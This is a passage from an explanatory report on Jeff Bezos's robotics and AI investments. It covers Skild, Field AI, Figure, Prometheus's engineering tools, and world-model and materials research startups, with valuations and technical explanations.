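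Skild AI, Field AI and Generalist AI, like Physical Intelligence, concentrate on software. Skild wants one model to run almost any robot body. Field AI sells to construction firms, data-centre operators and defence companies, and its software runs on the robot without a cloud connection. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M at a $10B* that Field AI had signed preliminary terms for a round at five times its previous valuation. Generalist, which has the lowest valuation of the four, raised $400 million in June, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026).

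The table uses figures from Dina, Stanciuc and Bloomberg for the four software companies.

| Company | Latest valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | $14 billion (January 2026) | Over $100 million a year, at the September rate |
| Physical Intelligence | $11.5 billion (2026); in talks at about $20 billion | Reportedly none |
| Field AI | $10 billion (October 2026, not yet closed) | Over $135 million, including signed contracts |
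| Generalist AI | $2 billion (June 2026) | Not public |

Skild's valuation is at most 140 times its annualized revenue, close to the multiple investors paid for Perplexity when Bezos first invested. Field AI's multiple appears lower, but it is based on a figure that includes contracts that have not yet become revenue.

The other two companies sell more specialized machines. Collaborative Robotics, founded by Amazon's former robotics chief Brad Porter, makes wheeled robots that move carts. RIVR, a Swiss company, makes delivery robots with wheels on their legs. Amazon reportedly bought RIVR in March 2026.

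Venture funds usually avoid backing direct competitors, because companies share their plans with investors. Bezos has backed four companies with overlapping businesses, which is consistent with being a mostly passive investor. He can't expect all four to dominate the market for robot software, so his investments suggest more confidence in the field than in any one design. Most of the four make software that works across many robots, but they may not have received most of his money. The only known amount is the $100 million for Figure, which builds its own robots.

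### Amazon's interest

Bezos also has a commercial reason to want robots to succeed, whoever makes them. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and better robots could cut the cost of picking, packing and delivery. If better robots added $100 billion to Amazon's value, his 8% stake would gain $8 billion, as much as a $100 million startup investment would be worth if it grew eightyfold.

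Amazon's investments overlap with Bezos's. An Amazon-affiliated fund put $50 million into the same Figure funding round as Bezos, Gurman and Tan report. Amazon had also backed Agility Robotics, whose robots it was testing in a warehouse. In June 2026, Amazon was among the investors in NEURA, a German robot maker.

But Bezos would collect that $8 billion even if he had never invested in a robotics startup. Amazon's interest explains his personal investments only if his money speeds up the development of useful robots. It probably made little difference in the larger rounds. Figure originally sought $500 million and would have raised about $575 million without him. His money may have mattered more to a small company such as RIVR, whose delivery robots also had an obvious use at Amazon.

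The software companies fit this explanation less well. Field AI's main customers are outside retail, and Physical Intelligence became known for robots that fold laundry and make coffee. A general model could eventually work in Amazon's warehouses, and Ultra, a Physical Intelligence partner, already uses the company's software to pack customer orders. But Amazon could buy such software without Bezos owning part of the supplier. His years at Amazon may well have drawn his attention to robotics, but the prospect of a large return is a simpler explanation for most of these stakes.

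## Prometheus and the 2026 investments in new kinds of AI model

Bezos spends most of his working time on Prometheus, which builds AI tools for people who design physical products such as engines and chips. He runs it with Vik Bajaj, a physicist and chemist who was a director at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. In 2026 Bezos also invested in several research companies whose models learn mainly from something other than text.

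### From founding investor to co-chief executive

Bezos was a founding investor in Prometheus in late 2024 and later took a job there because he "couldn't sit on the sidelines", GeekWire (2026) reports. The New York Times revealed the company in November 2025, when it had $6.2 billion in funding, according to Lichtenberg's *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* (2025). Bezos was the largest backer of that funding round. He invested again in June 2026, when Prometheus raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation. He said Prometheus needed so much money because computing power is expensive and the company has to build its own specialized training data.

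Sources disagree about the total. PYMNTS gives more than $18 billion, the sum of the two rounds. *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI* (宇航猿, 2026) gives about $14.5 billion, citing a talk by Bezos and Bajaj on 17 November, and notes that the June figure included some earlier commitments. If so, adding the two rounds counts about $3.7 billion twice.

### What an "artificial general engineer" would do

Bezos and Bajaj call their goal an "artificial general engineer", a system that could help design almost any physical product. In Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*, Bezos gives the example of a customer who wants an existing jet engine with 10% more thrust. He says this could take ten years today, and that Prometheus's tools should make such work at least ten times faster.

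The request is harder to meet than it sounds, because one change to an engine forces others. To produce more thrust, the engine must move more air or expel it faster. A larger fan adds weight and puts more stress on its blades. Burning more fuel heats the turbine, which may then need a different alloy or more cooling air, and diverting that air makes the engine less efficient. Engineers have to recheck the design after each change, then build prototypes and test them.

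They do much of this checking by simulation. Conventional software divides a part into small cells and solves equations for heat, stress or airflow across them. Prometheus trains neural networks to approximate the results, according to 宇航猿. Suppose a full simulation takes ten hours and a trained network takes one second. Checking 10,000 designs would take more than 11 years of computer time with full simulations, but under three hours with the network. Engineers could then run full simulations on only the best few. But training the network requires many full simulations, and it may be badly wrong about designs unlike those in its training data.

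To achieve Bezos's tenfold improvement, Prometheus would have to reduce the number of prototypes and tests as well as speed up design, and aviation regulators would have to accept the results. If design took six years of a ten-year programme and physical testing and certification took the other four, even instant design would leave a four-year programme.

### Where the data comes from

Developers of language models could start with text from the web, but Bezos and Bajaj acknowledge that there is no comparable "Internet of manufacturing data". They told Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, that they use the laws of physics and test results from manufacturers they would not name. Bajaj said they create most of the data themselves, and in November he said much of it comes from the company's own simulations.

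A model can learn from simulations only what their equations include. In November Bezos talked about precision casting, in which experienced workers look for cracks on X-ray images, add insulation to parts of the mould and try again. Many factories don't record this work digitally. Bezos also advised companies with unique data to guard it closely, which is sensible for them but makes it harder for Prometheus to learn from that data.

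One way around this would be to own the factories. Press reports in early 2026 said Bezos was seeking as much as $100 billion for an affiliated company that would buy manufacturers, which Axios expected to supply Prometheus with data. Bezos described something smaller in June, telling CNBC that Prometheus might buy parts of companies that could benefit from its technology.

### Results so far

At the November talk, Bezos said that Prometheus's tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, and that the same work would take months for a team of 10 to 20 people (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Such A Funny Idea*). 宇航猿 puts the usual time at six to nine months, which would make the tools several hundred times faster. But Prometheus has not published the designs or shown how the finished parts performed, and a chip that passes every simulation can still fail when it is manufactured.

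In another test, an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system, in a single prompt, to redesign it. The system compared several layouts and chose two rotors turning in opposite directions on one mast, much like the real helicopter. It also calculated how wide the blades should be for the thin Martian air and asked him questions when his request was unclear. This shows that the software can carry a design through several steps. It is weaker evidence that the system can invent, because NASA's helicopter is well documented and the model may have learned the answer in training.

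Blue Origin is testing the tools on two projects. This lets Prometheus learn from demanding engineers, but Bezos owns Blue Origin, so its interest is weak evidence that other companies would pay. Prometheus has not announced a date for its first product. It has grown from about 150 employees in June to about 250 in November, and in August it leased a large industrial building in West Oakland with a heavy-duty power supply.

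An early Prometheus researcher, whom 宇航猿 quotes anonymously, doubted the plan, saying that no general engineer exists because the fields differ so much. Two other researchers turned down a proposal to lead Prometheus and started Accelerated Understanding instead, according to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026). In August they presented a model for inputs and outputs that may be too large for a single computer.

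### Why Prometheus is better evidence than a minority stake

Bezos's decision to work at Prometheus shows more confidence in the company than his money does. Even a $3 billion investment would be only about 1% of his estimated fortune. By working there, he gave up time he could have spent on Blue Origin or Amazon, and a public failure would be his own. He also made the decision after watching the company for some time as an investor.

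Bezos could have good reasons to run Prometheus even if he thought it would probably fail. He appears to enjoy the work, which he called "a good grind", and better engineering software would help Blue Origin even if Prometheus never justified its valuation. So his role is good evidence that he considers AI for engineering important and possible within a reasonable time, but not of how likely he thinks Prometheus is to succeed.

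CNBC and FINTRX counted Prometheus among the family office's five AI deals in June, which makes the month look more like a change in strategy than it was. Prometheus is Bezos's own company, while the other four were founded by other people. The five rounds raised about $13.6 billion in total, 88% of it for Prometheus, so any estimate of where the office's money is going that uses round totals will mostly reflect Prometheus.

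### The research companies

The table shows the rounds in which Bezos or his office invested. All were announced or reported in June 2026 except the AMI Labs and Periodic Labs rounds.

| Company | Round | Valuation | Bezos's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion (March 2026) | $3.5 billion before the new money | One of five co-leads |
| Flourish | $500 million | $2.5 billion | Close to $100 million |
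| CuspAI | About $400 million | $2.6 billion | Reported lead |
| General Intuition | $320 million | $2.3 billion | Participant |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million (September 2025) | Not given | Participant |

**General Intuition** trains models on video-game clips from Medal, an app that players use to record and share their games. Unlike ordinary video, the recordings include the player's actions, such as key presses. If a car on the screen turns left, the picture alone may not show whether the player steered or another car pushed it. With the actions included, a model can learn to predict which action a skilled player would take and what the screen will show after each action. A model that makes the second kind of prediction is called a world model, the term for a model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions.

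According to PYMNTS, the company says it has billions of such clips, from an app with 17 million monthly users. It plans to use its world models to generate new environments where other AI systems can practise. Text describes actions but seldom records them moment by moment, so the clips give the company an advantage in data. It is less certain that skills learned from games will carry over to physical machines, because games simplify physics and players tend to save their most dramatic moments rather than ordinary ones.

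**AMI Labs** also builds world models, but with a different design. Its founder, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist and has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. The total is roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train the largest language models. Comparing bytes overstates the information in vision relative to text, because one moment of sight is usually almost identical to the next, while text is much less repetitive.

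LeCun's preferred design does not try to predict every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and usually irrelevant. Instead, an encoder E turns an earlier scene x and a later scene y into short lists of numbers. A predictor P then estimates the second list from the first and the action a taken in between. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖².

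The encoder could give every scene the same numbers, which would reduce the error to zero and teach the model nothing. Designers therefore add a constraint that keeps the numbers varied. To plan, the software tries sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one that ends closest to the encoded goal. A language model can also write a plan, but LeCun objects that it does so word by word, without checking the likely result of each action.

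**Flourish** is looking for models that use less energy and keep learning after release. A standard language model's parameters stop changing once training ends, so anything it learns in a conversation has to be stored elsewhere. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information. The company wants to cut that consumption more than tenfold, according to the same article. Its laboratory will study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may play a central role in how the brain processes information.

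Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years, but neuroscientists do not agree on what the columns compute, or even whether they are a meaningful unit. The investment fits an interest Bezos described in a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, when he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts and that a teenager learns to drive with far less practice than a self-driving car. Bezos may also have had a personal reason to take the company seriously, because one of its founders, Rob Williams, is a former Amazon executive.

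**CuspAI** wants to let a customer list the properties of a material, such as strength or heat tolerance, and receive suitable chemical compositions. Its models are "synthesis-aware", Dina writes, meaning they should suggest only materials that someone can make. Materials software commonly lacks this ability and can propose compounds that perform well in simulation but that no laboratory knows how to produce. The round reportedly valued the company at five times its level nine months earlier, so leading it took more confidence than an early investment would have.

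**Periodic Labs** uses AI systems to propose experiments and automated laboratories to carry them out. Its founders, who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argue that leading models have already used most of the text on the web and that new scientific knowledge has to come from experiments. Journals also rarely publish failed experiments, which a model needs to learn what doesn't work. The New York Times compared Periodic's approach with that of Prometheus, according to American Bazaar. Both companies want models to learn from physical results, but Periodic is looking for new materials and Prometheus wants to design finished products.

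The family office's July investment in Oratomic was less relevant to these ideas, because the company is developing quantum computers.

### Whether Bezos doubts language models

Nearly all of this money supports companies that say text is not enough, and Bezos has made the same argument about engineering. He said in November that he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a terrible gymnast. He added that six great physicists, including Newton and Einstein, would probably struggle to build a toaster oven, because understanding Maxwell's equations is not the same as knowing how to make one. The toaster example raises a doubt about Prometheus's approach, since the company generates much of its own data from physical laws. Its simulations deal with actual parts rather than general theory, but they may still omit the practical knowledge Bezos has in mind.

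Someone can doubt that language models can design an engine and still think they are useful or profitable, and several of the companies Bezos backs depend on them. Perplexity relies on other developers' language models, and Physical Intelligence built its first robot model on one trained on images and text. Prometheus almost certainly uses one too, since its system can interpret a written request and ask questions about it. In November 2025, Prometheus bought General Agents, which made AI agents that operate a computer.

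Contextual AI is further evidence that Bezos Expeditions does not doubt language models in general. The office invested in the company's $80 million round in August 2024 and still listed it in February 2026. Like Perplexity, Contextual AI needs a language model to write its answers. The office also invested in Humans&, which is developing models to help people work together, a task that depends heavily on language.

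Bezos is also exposed to language models through Amazon, where he is the largest individual shareholder (Nusca, 2025, *Jeff Bezos will co-lead a new AI startup*). 宇航猿 reports that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Bezos's 8% share of that investment is up to $2 billion, about twenty times what he reportedly gave Flourish. Amazon made the decision and gained a very large customer, so the investment doesn't prove that Bezos believes in Anthropic. But someone who thought language models were a dead end would probably be uncomfortable with so much of his wealth in a company that depends on them.

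Price may explain this pattern of investments better than doubt about language models. The leading developers of language models were already worth hundreds of billions of dollars by 2026, so a new investor could not expect a twentyfold return. A company such as Flourish, valued at $2.5 billion, could still produce one. Bezos also has less reason to buy exposure to Anthropic with his own money, because he already gains from its success through Amazon. An investor who expected language models to do very well could therefore have chosen the same startups.

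### His statements on invention and jobs

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, Bezos compared AI to electricity and called it a layer that can improve everything. His investments fit that description, since they range from office work to materials, but so would almost any large set of AI investments. His views on invention match Prometheus more closely. Asked in June 2026 what makes societies wealthy, he told CNBC that "the answer is invention" (Richmond, 2026, *Is Jeff Bezos' New Startup An Even Bigger Idea than Amazon?*). He was promoting Prometheus at the time, but he had made much the same argument in Turin the previous October, before the company was publicly known.

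He also expects AI to cause a shortage of workers. He said so on CNBC in May, according to Hoffman, and again in Paris on 17 June, as TechNews' *AI 不會搶飯碗 貝佐斯：人類反而有更多事做* (2026) reports. He reasons that cheaper invention leads to many more projects, each of which needs people.

Bezos told Hoffman that work which now takes 100 engineers ten years might take ten engineers one year. That would cut the labour from 1,000 years to ten, so the number of projects would have to rise a hundredfold to keep the same number of engineers employed. In another June interview, he predicted more than ten times as many opportunities if the cost of invention fell to a tenth. In his example, a tenfold rise in projects would still leave engineers with 90% less work. Total employment could still grow, because other people would build and sell the new products. His investments don't depend on that growth, and Prometheus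 could make a great deal of money even if its customers hired fewer engineers.

### Investment and risk

Bezos told Fridman in 2023 that AI was more likely to help and even save people than to destroy them. None of the companies in the table presented its fundraising as an investment in AI safety. AMI Labs came closest by listing safety and controllability among its design goals, but its pitch was mainly about more capable AI. LeCun argues that a system that plans by predicting results can be required to reject plans that break certain rules, though this depends on the predictions being right.

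It would be a mistake to conclude from these investments that Bezos thinks the risks are small. Suppose there is a probability q of an AI catastrophe that would make all money worthless. In that case it doesn't matter whether he invested or kept his cash. Using the earlier break-even terms, where p is the company's chance of success, M the growth in its valuation and d the dilution, his expected gain from investing a dollar rather than keeping it is

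(1 − q)[pM(1 − d) − 1].

Whether this is positive depends only on the part in square brackets. An investor who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who put it at 30% would therefore make the same choice, as long as neither thought the investment itself changed the risk. That assumption is reasonable for a small share of a round that other investors were eager to join. It is less reasonable for Prometheus, where Bezos supplies both money and leadership. However, for a tool that designs engines and valves, faulty products are a more immediate concern than losing control of AI.
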